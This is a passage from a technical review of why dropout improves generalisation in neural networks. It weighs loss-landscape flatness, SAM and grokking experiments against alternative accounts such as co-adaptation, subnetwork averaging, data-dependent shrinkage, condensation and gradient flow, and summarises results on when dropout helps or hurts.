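Correlations can't show the effect of deliberately changing flatness. SAM comes closer to testing it. SAM aims to lower the worst loss near the current weights. Each step moves the weights a fixed distance, called the radius, in the direction of the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

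SAM often improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared SAM, ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Eigen-SAM on CIFAR-100, averaging five runs. Eigen-SAM is a variant of SAM designed to control the largest Hessian eigenvalue more effectively.

| Network | Ordinary training | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 69.12% | 70.53% | 70.51% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.60% | 74.86% | 74.80% |
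| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.47% | 83.55% | 82.81% |

SAM improved accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, which is the best practical argument that flatness improves generalisation. However, Eigen-SAM did no better than SAM. One might have expected it to do better if a small largest eigenvalue were the reason for SAM's gain.

Wen, Li and Ma examined whether flatness explains generalisation in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization* (2023). In small ReLU networks, they found that the answer depended on the architecture. In one kind of network, every flattest solution generalised. In another, some of the flattest solutions did not generalise, and neither did the ones SAM found. In a third, some of the flattest solutions also failed to generalise, but SAM found solutions that did. Flatness alone can't explain SAM's success there, because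 some equally flat solutions fail.

### Regularised networks that are sharper

If better generalisation required flatter solutions, methods that reduce overfitting should usually make networks flatter. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested this with SAM, weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly rotated and cropped images). They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers from ten starting points each. For each starting point, they used the same initial weights and data order with every method.

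The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 go against the usual expectation (a higher value of relative flatness means a sharper network).

| Training method | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap, percentage points | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 28.1 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 89 |
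| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 4,971 |

The unregularised network was the flattest and least accurate, while the sharpest network was the most accurate. The Fisher–Rao norm, which is also meant to be unaffected by rescaling the layers, showed the same pattern. Some SAM results did not fit this pattern. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone gave a slightly flatter and more accurate network, as did SAM with a very small radius on CIFAR-10. With a radius of 0.5, SAM made the CIFAR-10 network much sharper, and accuracy fell to 62.9%.

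Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. To illustrate this, they trained networks to tell which of two concentric circles a point lay on. Moving the circles closer together made the networks sharper, although all still classified every test point correctly.

A defender of flatness can object that the comparison mixes up sharpness and confidence. The unregularised ResNet had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 for the right class. For the last layer, relative flatness depends on 1 − ‖π‖², where π is the vector of class probabilities. This is about 0.0002 when the right class has probability 0.9999 and 0.02 when the probability is 0.99, so a fall in confidence can raise the measure a hundredfold. The networks trained with augmentation also fitted slightly less of the training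 data.

But if this objection is right and relative flatness varies so much with confidence, the measure isn't a reliable guide to overfitting under cross-entropy. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained the same ResNet on randomly assigned labels. Replacing every label raised relative flatness only from 34 to 47, far less than augmentation did, even though a network that learns random labels has learned nothing useful about the classes.

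Their results also help reconcile the conflicting correlation studies. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps, but there was no such relationship among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A pattern within one group can weaken, disappear or reverse when different groups are pooled. The experiments did not include dropout, so it is not known whether it would follow the same pattern as augmentation.

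### Grokking and the claim that flatness is necessary

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves. The standard example is modular addition, such as (a + b) mod 97, with the network trained on some of the possible pairs and tested on the rest. Because memorising and generalising happen at different times, researchers can see what changes when generalisation begins.

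Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on such tasks for a million steps with strong weight decay. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised, then fell sharply around the time it began to generalise. They compared this with neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's outputs cluster around a single point for each class. Clustering began earlier, during memorisation, and preventing it on CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy.

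Han and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewarded sharp solutions, and this delayed generalisation in ResNets on CIFAR-10, vision transformers on ImageNet and language models on the sentiment dataset SST-5. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, but they don't claim that it is enough. Their theory also requires the training examples to represent new data well in terms of the network's features, so a flat solution with unsuitable features can still generalise poorly.

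This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it depends on what the added term changed. Computing relative flatness exactly is expensive, so Han and colleagues used an upper bound for the last layer,

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖π‖²),

averaged over examples, where W contains the last layer's weights and h its inputs. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this quantity can change while every prediction stays the same.

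Class probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores. Suppose there are two classes, h = 1, and the weights are 1 and −1. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9. The difference is still 2, so the probabilities and the exact relative flatness don't change, but ‖W‖² rises from 2 to 202 and the bound rises 101-fold. A training method that rewards a large bound can therefore increase the part of the weights that the classes share without making the predictor sharper.

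Opazo tested the consequences on 45 pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair made the same predictions, but the bound was 100 times larger for one of them. After one training step with the added term, their predictions differed in every pair. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class before computing the bound removed the problem.

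The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In ordinary ResNets, the shared part initially raised the bound by only 10–12%, and weight decay then removed most of that increase. So the flaw may have had little effect at the start of the experiments by Han and colleagues. But it can grow under the added term, because that term rewards larger shared weights at every step.

Opazo then repeated the long training runs. On CIFAR-10, the term lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and accuracy recovered after the term was removed. But the runs did not consistently show delayed generalisation after memorisation. Three of the five memorised the training data without falling at least ten points behind on test data, and the other two fell at least ten points behind without memorising. Two versions with the corrected bound showed the full pattern, one in a single run out of five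 and the other in two out of five. The term clearly interferes with learning, but these runs do not establish whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

### Flatness without generalisation in grokking

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, reversed the intervention and pushed networks toward flat solutions. The experiments trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the pairs for training. A run counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 99% on both the training and validation pairs.

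None of the 180 runs with SAM alone succeeded at any radius tested, and neither did any of the 20 runs without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, alone or combined with SAM, 99% succeeded. The table shows averages for the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, with a SAM radius of 0.75.

| Training method | Successful runs | Passes through the data before success | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness (upper bound) |
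|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | – | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | – | 0.00004 | 0.3 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 0.16 | 15 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 5 of 5 | 3,290 | 0.92 | 784 |

Training with SAM alone gave by far the flattest networks, but they had only memorised the training data. So flatness isn't enough for generalisation, even in networks that ordinary training methods reach. The networks trained with both SAM and weight decay generalised, despite being sharper than the memorising ones by both measures. That also counts against the claim that flatness is necessary, at least if the claim is that sharpness must be below some fixed level.

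Confidence also complicates this comparison, because without weight decay the scores can keep growing, and larger scores reduce the curvature of cross-entropy. Han and colleagues could also reply that their claim is about how relative flatness changes within a run, not how it differs between training methods.

SAM did help when combined with weight decay. At the best radius, the network needed about a quarter as many passes through the data to generalise as it did with weight decay alone. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so the saving in computation was smaller. Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness, because within a certain range a larger radius usually made it larger. But the faster runs in the table ended at sharper solutions, so any such effect must come from SAM's behaviour during training and not from the flatness of the final network.

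### A memorising network that is just as flat

Harwani also constructed two networks by hand that have the same trace, although only one implements the rule. Each input consists of d numbers that are 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. The generalising network needs four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers.

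In both networks, exactly one hidden unit responds to any training example. The gradient of the output has the same length in both, so with squared loss the trace is also the same. For d = 10, 100 training examples and a hidden activation of 1, the trace is 12 in both. But the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises, is 9,200 in the memorising network and 16 in the generalising one.

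The exact formula for the last hidden layer gives the dropout penalty in this example. When one unit produces the whole output, the penalty at p = 0.5 is also the same for both networks, at 0.5. Now suppose each network has 400 hidden units and fills them with equal copies of its original units. The generalising network has four original units, so it can have 100 copies of each, which cuts the penalty to 0.5/100 = 0.005. The memorising network needs 100 units, one for each example, so it can have only four copies of each, and its penalty is 0.5/4 = 0.125.

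The trace stays at 12 in both networks if the copies' activations are scaled down by the right amount. In this constructed case, dropout favours the general rule over memorisation because the rule leaves more units free to serve as backups. This preference doesn't depend on either network being flatter.

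## Other explanations of why dropout helps

Dropout could lower test error for reasons unrelated to flatness. Researchers have proposed several other explanations. Some describe the dropout penalty in different words, while others involve a separate effect.

### Breaking up co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues proposed that dropout stops units from relying on specific other units. Suppose two hidden units contribute 3 and −2 to an output that should be 1. They fit the training example perfectly, but only because the second unit offsets the first one's error, and on a new input it may not offset it correctly. Dropping single units strongly discourages this. With p = 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss, the dropout penalty is 0.5 × (9 + 4) = 6.5, compared with 0.25 if each unit contributes ½.

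Structural dropout discourages units from relying on each other only when they belong to different parts. If two units with contributions of 3 and −2 belong to the same channel and training drops whole channels, the penalty is 0.5 × (3 − 2)² = 0.5, the same as for two contributions of ½. Units within a channel can still rely on each other because they are always kept or dropped together.

The original evidence for the co-adaptation explanation came from looking at what the units had learned. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST. The first layer's features looked like pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it. Simpler features fit the explanation, but the comparison was visual and did not measure how much any unit depended on the others. Chizat and colleagues still describe the explanation as hypothetical.

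Co-adaptation concerns the effect of removing whole units, rather than the small weight changes that define flatness. A confident classifier can have a very flat loss and still fail when it loses one unit. If dropout helps by reducing co-adaptation, test error should depend on how much removing units harms performance, even among equally flat networks.

### Averaging many subnetworks

Averaging the predictions of many different networks usually reduces test error. Hinton and colleagues suggested that dropout does this cheaply, because the full network approximates an average over all its subnetworks. When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer of a classifier, the full network computes a particular kind of average exactly. The softmax function turns the class scores z_k into probabilities π_k = e^(z_k)/Σ_l e^(z_l), and the argument runs as follows:

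1. Under mask m, class k has the score z_k(m). Each score is a sum over the kept units, which training multiplies by 1/p, so its average over masks is the full network's score z_k.
2. The logarithm of the probability is ln π_k(m) = z_k(m) − ln Σ_l e^(z_l(m)).
3. Averaging this over masks gives z_k − c, where c is the same for every class.
4. The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean, so the geometric mean of the probabilities is e^(z_k)/e^c. Dividing by the sum over classes cancels e^c and leaves the full network's softmax output.

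For example, suppose there are two classes, p = 0.5, and each of two units raises the right class's score by 1 relative to the other class. The score differences in the four subnetworks are 4, 2, 2 and 0, which give the right class probabilities of 0.982, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.5. The ordinary average of these probabilities is 0.811, but their normalised geometric mean is 0.881, exactly what the full network predicts.

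In deeper networks, the full network only approximates this average. Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, analysed networks of sigmoid units layer by layer. They replaced each unit's average output with its normalised geometric mean, which equals the sigmoid of the unit's average input. The average input is a weighted sum of the average outputs of the layer below. The replacement is the only approximation, but it is made at every layer. They sampled 10,000 masks per input in a network with four hidden layers and found that the error grew very slowly from layer to layer.

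Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, tested how well the full network approximates the geometric mean of its subnetworks' predictions. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten rectified linear units each, small enough to run all 2²⁰ subnetworks and compute the mean exactly. On seven classification tasks, the full network's test error did not differ significantly from that of the exact mean. The approximation is less certain when training drops whole blocks, because dropping one block also changes the input to all later blocks.

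Even if the average is accurate, averaging may not be the reason dropout works. Warde-Farley and colleagues also trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with its own fixed mask and a random resample of the training data. Together, these networks had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout, so sharing weights between subnetworks seems to matter too. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, because 360 is a small fraction of the possible subnetworks and the training settings had been chosen for dropout.

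The averaging account is also closely related to the dropout penalty. When the full network computes the average exactly, its advantage over its subnetworks is their average loss minus its own, which on the training data is the dropout penalty by definition. In the example with four subnetworks, the average loss is 0.241 and the full network's loss is 0.127, so the penalty is 0.114. Ordinary ensembles benefit when their members disagree, but training with dropout reduces disagreement on the training data. If averaging explains the lower test error, the full network should beat its subnetworks by more on new inputs where they disagree more, however flat the loss is.

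Warde-Farley and colleagues then tested whether random masks are enough on their own, using a method they call dropout boosting. The mask selects which subnetwork's weights to update, but each update is computed to improve the prediction of the whole ensemble, which the full network approximates. Units are therefore not trained to compensate for the ones the mask removes. In 50 matched pairs of runs, dropout boosting did no better on average than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, while standard dropout consistently did better.

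This result suggests that dropout helps by making subnetworks predict well, not just by randomising the updates. But Chizat and colleagues tested a network with 4,000 hidden units and found that masking only the updates worked almost as well as full dropout. Width could explain the difference, since the penalty shrinks in very wide networks, but the experiments also differed in depth and task.

### Shrinkage that depends on the data

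Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied dropout in models without hidden layers. One of these is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class from a weighted sum of input features. If π_i is the predicted probability for example i, x_ij is the value of feature j and w_j is its weight, the second-order dropout penalty is

(1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_i π_i(1 − π_i) Σ_j x_ij² w_j².

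Weight decay penalises every large weight, but a large weight adds little to dropout's penalty if its feature is rare and the model is confident whenever the feature occurs. Suppose p = 0.5 and two words both have a weight of 2, so weight decay penalises them equally. One word occurs in all 100 documents, with a predicted probability of 0.5 each time, and adds 50 to dropout's penalty. The other occurs in four documents, with a predicted probability of 0.9 each time, and adds only 0.72.

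Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They scaled the features to the same average squared size, so differences in scale could not explain the result. With 75 training examples, accuracy on test examples that contained a useful feature was 73% with dropout and 66% with weight decay. Accuracy on all test examples was 55% with dropout and 53% with weight decay.

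Their analysis also complicates the co-adaptation account. They point out that dropout favours a rare feature if other features help make the prediction confident whenever the rare feature is active, and they describe such features as positively co-adapted. Dropout can therefore favour features that support each other, even though it discourages features from correcting each other's mistakes.

Dropout also doesn't always act by shrinking the weights. Helmbold and Long showed in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) that its penalty in linear classification can stay bounded as the weights grow, and can even fall as a weight increases. For a single feature with x = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact penalty is 0.097 at a weight of 1 and 0.347 at a weight of 10, and it never rises above 0.347. The weight decay penalty grows a hundredfold over the same range. They also constructed some data sources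 that suit dropout better than weight decay, and others that suit weight decay better.

For logistic regression, the sum over i of π_i(1 − π_i)x_ij² is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w_j. Up to a constant, the penalty is therefore the sum over j of w_j² ∂²L/∂w_j², which measures how sensitive the loss is to proportional changes in the weights. The shrinkage account is consistent with this form of flatness, because both describe the same quantity, but it competes with the claim that dropout helps by reducing the trace. The shrinkage account predicts that dropout has the largest advantage over weight decay when the useful features are rare, whatever happens to the trace.

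Wager and colleagues describe the same sum as an estimate of the Fisher information. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) also links dropout to Fisher information and concludes that dropout "flattens the model manifold". Here, flatness refers to the set of probability distributions that a model can represent, not the loss landscape.

### Equal hidden units and low rank

Besides equalising the hidden units of a linear network with one hidden layer, dropout favours simpler functions, as Mianjy and colleagues also proved. A linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, which we can split into perpendicular input directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. With r equally important hidden units, the penalty for squared error becomes

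(1 − p)/(pr) × (sum of the singular values)².

For inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, minimising the effective loss subtracts the same amount from every singular value of the true matrix and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the true singular values are 3 and 0.8, and p = 0.5. With two hidden units, the network learns singular values of 2 and 0, losing the weaker direction. With 100 hidden units, it learns about 2.96 and 0.76 and keeps both. At the same drop rate, dropout therefore biases a wide network towards low rank much less than a narrow one.

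A lower rank can reduce overfitting if the weak directions mostly reflect noise, but it hurts if they carry real information. Rescaling the layers changes the trace but not the rank. So if dropout helps by lowering the rank, the benefit should depend on the drop rate and the width, not on the balance between layers.

### Condensation

In nonlinear networks, dropout can cause condensation, in which many neurons in a layer learn the same feature and form groups with similar outputs. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) explain in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* that rectified linear units whose incoming weights point in the same direction can be merged into one without changing the function. A wide network can therefore behave like a much narrower one.

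Zhang and Xu derive this effect from the dropout penalty using two neurons and two training examples. We can illustrate their argument with the true function ReLU(x + 1) and training inputs x = 0 and x = 1. Both networks below fit the training data perfectly.

| | ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(2x) | ½ReLU(x + 1) + ½ReLU(x + 1) | True function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0 and x = 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
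| Output at x = −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Dropout penalty, p = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | – |

The neurons' outputs must add up to 1 on the first example and 2 on the second. The penalty is lowest when each neuron supplies half of the total on both examples, so the neurons become identical. In this case, the network also gives the right answers on new inputs, because the true function needs only one neuron. Zhang and Xu note that condensation does not occur with a single training example, since neurons can then contribute equally to the output without pointing in the same direction.

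In the main test of generalisation, a small "teacher" network with two tanh neurons and six free parameters generated the data, and a "student" network with 1,000 tanh neurons learned from them. Averaged over ten runs, the student generalised well with dropout once it had more than six training examples, but badly without dropout. This is what one would expect if the student behaved like a network as small as the teacher, but such a simple teacher also suits a method that favours simple functions.

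Other experiments link condensation to the penalty rather than to noise in general. Zhang and Xu trained a network without dropout until it fitted the data, then either switched on dropout or added the penalty without masks. The neurons condensed in both cases. Training with minibatches of two examples, which is also very noisy, did not have this effect. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, dropout also reduced the number of distinct weight directions.

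Small initial weights, like dropout, can cause condensation. Xu and colleagues describe a network with one convolutional layer, trained on MNIST from very small initial weights and without minibatch noise. Its filters settled into two opposite directions, and its test accuracy was 97.6%. If condensation explains why dropout helps, dropout should help less in networks that already condense because of small initial weights. The flatness account predicts this only if those networks are also flatter.

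### Less shared noise between neurons

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) uses another teacher and student to study how dropout limits the effect of wrong labels. Their network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights, and every training step uses a new random example. When the number of inputs is very large, a set of differential equations describes training exactly. Simulations with 50,000 inputs matched the equations closely.

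In the simplest case, the teacher has one neuron and the student has two. Each student neuron's weights have one part that points in the teacher's direction and another that comes from noise. If both neurons learn the same noise, their errors add up, while independent errors partly cancel. Both neurons learn similar noise when they train on every example together, and dropout makes their noise less similar by sometimes training each neuron alone.

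The size of this effect follows from their equations for early training, when the student's weights start at zero. The variance of each neuron's noise grows in proportion to p, because the neuron updates in a fraction p of the steps. The covariance between the two neurons grows in proportion to p², because they update together in a fraction p² of the steps. The correlation between their noise is therefore p. The useful part of each neuron also grows more slowly with dropout, so the best p balances faster learning against less correlated noise.

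Noisier labels shift this balance toward more dropout. At a learning rate of 1, the formula for early training gives a best drop rate of 0.09 without label noise, 0.51 with a noise variance of 0.5 and 0.66 with a variance of 1. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) extends the analysis to drop rates that change during training and describes the same balance.

The theory also shows where dropout stops helping:

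- Early in training, the best strategy is to use no dropout at all if one can also choose the best learning rate.
- At small learning rates, the best drop rate in a wide student is only about 0.08 during the plateau in the middle of training.
- If the teacher has several neurons, heavy dropout can permanently prevent each student neuron from specialising in one of them.

Noisy labels usually require more regularisation of any kind, so a best drop rate that rises with label noise is not specific evidence for this mechanism. A more specific prediction is that masking only the updates should give the same benefit early in training, because the student's output is then still close to zero and also applying the mask when computing it makes almost no difference. This mechanism is therefore distinct from the dropout penalty. The theory assumes that every example is new, so it does not cover memorisation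 of a fixed training set.

Mori and Mignacco's account, in which dropout makes neurons less alike, appears to conflict with condensation, which makes them more alike. Both accounts could be true if neurons share the real pattern but not the noise. However, in Mori and Mignacco's example, dropout also made each neuron align less closely with the teacher.

### Better gradient flow in deep networks

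Stochastic depth may also make very deep networks easier to train. Hayou and Ayed calculated how the gradient grows as it passes backward through an untrained residual network with very wide layers of rectified linear units. The skip connection passes the gradient on unchanged, and the block adds a second part that has the same average squared length and is uncorrelated with the first, so the gradient's average squared length doubles at each layer. With stochastic depth, the second part is present only with probability p_l, so the factor is 1 + p_l.

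Stochastic depth slows the growth of the squared length considerably but does not stop it. Over 50 layers, the squared length grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ without dropping and 6 × 10⁸ with p = 0.5. Hayou and Ayed measured the growth in a 50-layer network with p = 0.7 and found factors between 1.71 and 1.74 per layer, close to the predicted 1.7.

Better gradient flow can't explain all of the benefit, though. With Hayou and Ayed's 1/√L scaling, the growth factor per layer without dropping is only 1 + 1/L for a network of L layers, so the total growth stays below 2.72 at any depth. Stochastic depth still lowered the test error of their 110-layer network with this scaling.

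The two effects also change the training loss differently. If stochastic depth helps mainly by making training easier, the full network should fit the training data better or reach the same fit sooner. If it helps by regularising, test error can fall without a better fit to the training data.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Co-adaptation, data-dependent shrinkage, low rank and condensation all follow from the dropout penalty in different kinds of model. Training with the penalty but without masks should therefore preserve all four effects, so it can't show which one lowers test error. It can separate them from the less correlated noise that Mori and Mignacco describe, because that noise requires random updates. Masking only the updates removes the penalty but keeps the random updates.

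To test whether flatness explains dropout's benefit, one could train one group of networks with dropout and another without it, using SAM or a flatness penalty to make the second group as flat as the first. If flatness is the explanation, both groups should do equally well on new data. Flatness should be measured in a way that rescaling the weights does not affect, and the groups should have similar training losses and confidence. A complementary experiment would train with dropout but add a loss term that keeps sharpness at the level found without dropout.

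Structural dropout allows another test of the co-adaptation explanation. One could divide the same hidden units into groups of different sizes and drop whole groups, keeping the survival probability the same. Larger groups give units more room to co-adapt within their group. If co-adaptation matters, units should come to rely more on others in their own group, and test error should depend on the grouping even among equally flat networks.

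## Where random dropping helps and where it hurts

If dropout works by closing the generalisation gap, its benefit should depend on how often training reuses each example. When every example is new, the loss on the next minibatch measures performance on unseen data, so there is almost no gap to close. Dropout then only hurts, because training lowers the effective loss instead of the full network's loss. After many passes through a small dataset, the gap can be large, and dropout can help by reducing it. This prediction follows from every account in which dropout regularises, so confirming it would not show that flatness is the reason dropout helps.

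### Language models that see each text once

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested dropout on models that saw each training example only once. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion weights), which predicts the next word. They applied dropout to the attention and feed-forward parts, at a rate of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for Pythia.

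The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models trained this way also scored higher on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. BERT also did better without dropout on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and marginally better on MNLI. The paper plots these scores but does not tabulate them. In the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

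BERT trained without dropout was also easier to edit with MEND, a method that changes individual facts by adjusting the weights. Dropout made no difference with a second editing method. Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. That would fit a penalty that favours redundancy, but they did not look for the copies directly.

Dropping whole layers seems to have a similar cost, as in the language models of Elhoushi and colleagues.

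### Many passes through the same text

Developers increasingly have more computing power than new text to train on, so they reuse text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how, after a few passes over the same text, further repeats add almost nothing and the loss on held-out text eventually rises. The number of useful passes varies with the data. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a model trained on a small collection of mathematical text kept improving for about 50 passes before its accuracy fell sharply.

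Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With ordinary training, validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, and separately on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Training method | Average of six tasks | LAMBADA |
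|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (weight decay 0.1) | 46.83% | 44.05% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% | 50.82% |
| Dropout in the feed-forward parts, drop rate 0.1 | 51.30% | 56.63% |
| Diffusion language model | 48.08% | 47.74% |

Dropout raised the average by 4.5 percentage points, and nearly half of that gain came from LAMBADA. A drop rate of 0.3 also helped, but 0.5 was too high. These results and those for a single pass support the prediction, although neither study varied only the number of passes.

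Weight decay also helped, and accuracy was still rising at the largest value tested, so stronger weight decay might have matched dropout. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay severely harmed ordinary language models trained for 96 passes over a billion tokens. Models trained on repeated data thus seem to need some form of regularisation, and training random subnetworks is one way to provide it.

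A smaller gap between training and validation loss does not always mean better task performance. Dropping attention weights at a rate of 0.1 stopped validation loss from rising but did not significantly improve task performance. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that validation loss can rise without a fall in task accuracy, and they point out that overconfidence can distort cross-entropy.

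The two groups disagree about whether dropout can make an ordinary language model perform as well as a diffusion model. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden words, so it sees each repeated passage in many versions. Ni and colleagues found that dropout helped ordinary models but could not close the gap to diffusion models, while Gao and colleagues found that dropout did better than diffusion. They used different data and training settings, so the results do not establish which method is better in general. Both groups found that dropout helps an ordinary model when text is scarce.

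### Dropout only at the start of training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* that dropout can make the training data easier to fit if it stops early, whereas a regulariser normally makes it harder. They trained small image classifiers on ImageNet and by default used dropout only for the first 50 passes through the data. The table shows results for ViT-T, a small vision transformer, averaged over three runs.

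| Training method | Accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| Dropout throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Early dropout | 74.3% | 3.394 |
| Stochastic depth throughout | 72.6% | 3.681 |
| Early stochastic depth | 74.4% | 3.435 |

Dropout throughout training hurt, as one would expect in a network too small to overfit. Early dropout improved accuracy slightly and lowered the final training loss, as did early stochastic depth. Both results held in all four small architectures tested.

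The proposed explanation concerns the direction of the gradient. Liu, Xu and colleagues noticed that gradients were smaller with dropout, yet the weights moved further from their starting point, which suggested that successive steps pointed in more similar directions. They then compared each minibatch gradient with the gradient of the full network on the whole training set. Dropout improved the alignment between the two for about the first 1,000 steps and worsened it afterwards. Over the first 1,500 steps, dropout reduced the average error in direction by 13.6% in ViT-T, and stochastic depth reduced it by 18.7% in Swin-F, another small vision transformer.

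One interpretation is that dropout trades bias for variance. The minibatch gradient normally equals the true gradient on average but varies a lot. Dropout biases it, because the gradient then comes from subnetworks, but also makes it vary less. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so an unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has an error of 9, while an estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an error of 1² + 4 = 5.

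It is less clear why the variance should fall. At fixed weights, random masks add noise, so the total variance can fall only if the gradients averaged over masks differ less between minibatches than the full network's gradients do. The compared networks also had different weights, because dropout had already changed the course of training. Some of the better alignment may therefore reflect a different stage of learning.

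Results at different batch sizes give some support to this explanation. Early dropout helped with minibatches of up to 4,096 images but brought no meaningful gain at 8,192, where the minibatch gradient is already close to the true one. If dropout helped by finding flatter minima, we would expect it to help more with large minibatches, which Keskar and colleagues found lead to sharper minima. However, the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, so these results do not isolate the effect of batch size.

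Early dropout could still work through flatness, but only if it moved the weights into a flat region that they never left, because once dropout stops, training lowers the ordinary loss without the dropout penalty or noise. This would explain a smaller generalisation gap more naturally than a lower training loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues studied gradients and did not test whether the final networks were flatter.

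The results for larger networks look like ordinary regularisation. Early dropout did not help ViT-B, which has enough weights to overfit. Without stochastic depth, it had a training loss of 2.255 and an accuracy of 77.0%. Using stochastic depth throughout training raised the loss to 2.817 but also raised accuracy to 81.6%. Using it only after the first 50 passes raised accuracy further, to 82.3%.

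The benefit of early dropout has not carried over to language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout for the first 35% of training and got worse results than with no dropout. Early dropout is supposed to help models that, like theirs, do better without dropout than with it throughout training. But they tested only one stopping point, and in the image experiments early dropout was sensitive to the drop rate.

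When training repeats the data, turning off the noise early can also bring overfitting back. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested this with noise that randomly changes how text is split into tokens, not the network itself. In a run of 16 passes over the data, turning the noise off halfway first lowered the loss from 1.232 to 1.225 bits per byte. The loss then rose to 1.364, which was 0.093 higher than with the noise on throughout.

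### Small networks on ten datasets

Dropout may not help even when training reuses the same data many times. Opperman and colleagues compared nine regularisation methods on five numerical datasets and five image datasets, with 15 runs for each combination. They measured the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found.

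Dropout significantly improved results on two datasets, both numerical. The mean score rose from 0.911 to 0.925 for predicting stages of liver disease and from 0.861 to 0.867 for classifying telescope signals. The mean score did not rise on any image dataset, and it fell from 0.740 to 0.477 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.810 to 0.644 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Batch normalisation did better overall, improving results on three datasets and worsening them on none. Layer normalisation improved results on five datasets but worsened them on two.

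All of these networks made at least 100 passes through their data. The number of passes therefore matters less than whether the network overfits, which also depends on the network's size. Liu, Xu and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where the best drop rate fell, in some cases to zero, as the dataset grew or the network shrank.

The loss of 0.26 on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously large, because a drop rate of zero reproduces the baseline and a well-tuned drop rate should not do much worse. Opperman and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of passes first, then the drop rates separately, which puts dropout at a disadvantage if it needs longer training.

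The implementation may also have contributed. The convolutional layers dropped whole channels, but the fully connected layers used PyTorch's `Dropout1d`. If this function receives an ordinary minibatch of hidden activations, it drops all the activations of randomly chosen examples instead of individual units.

### Different subnetworks on different machines

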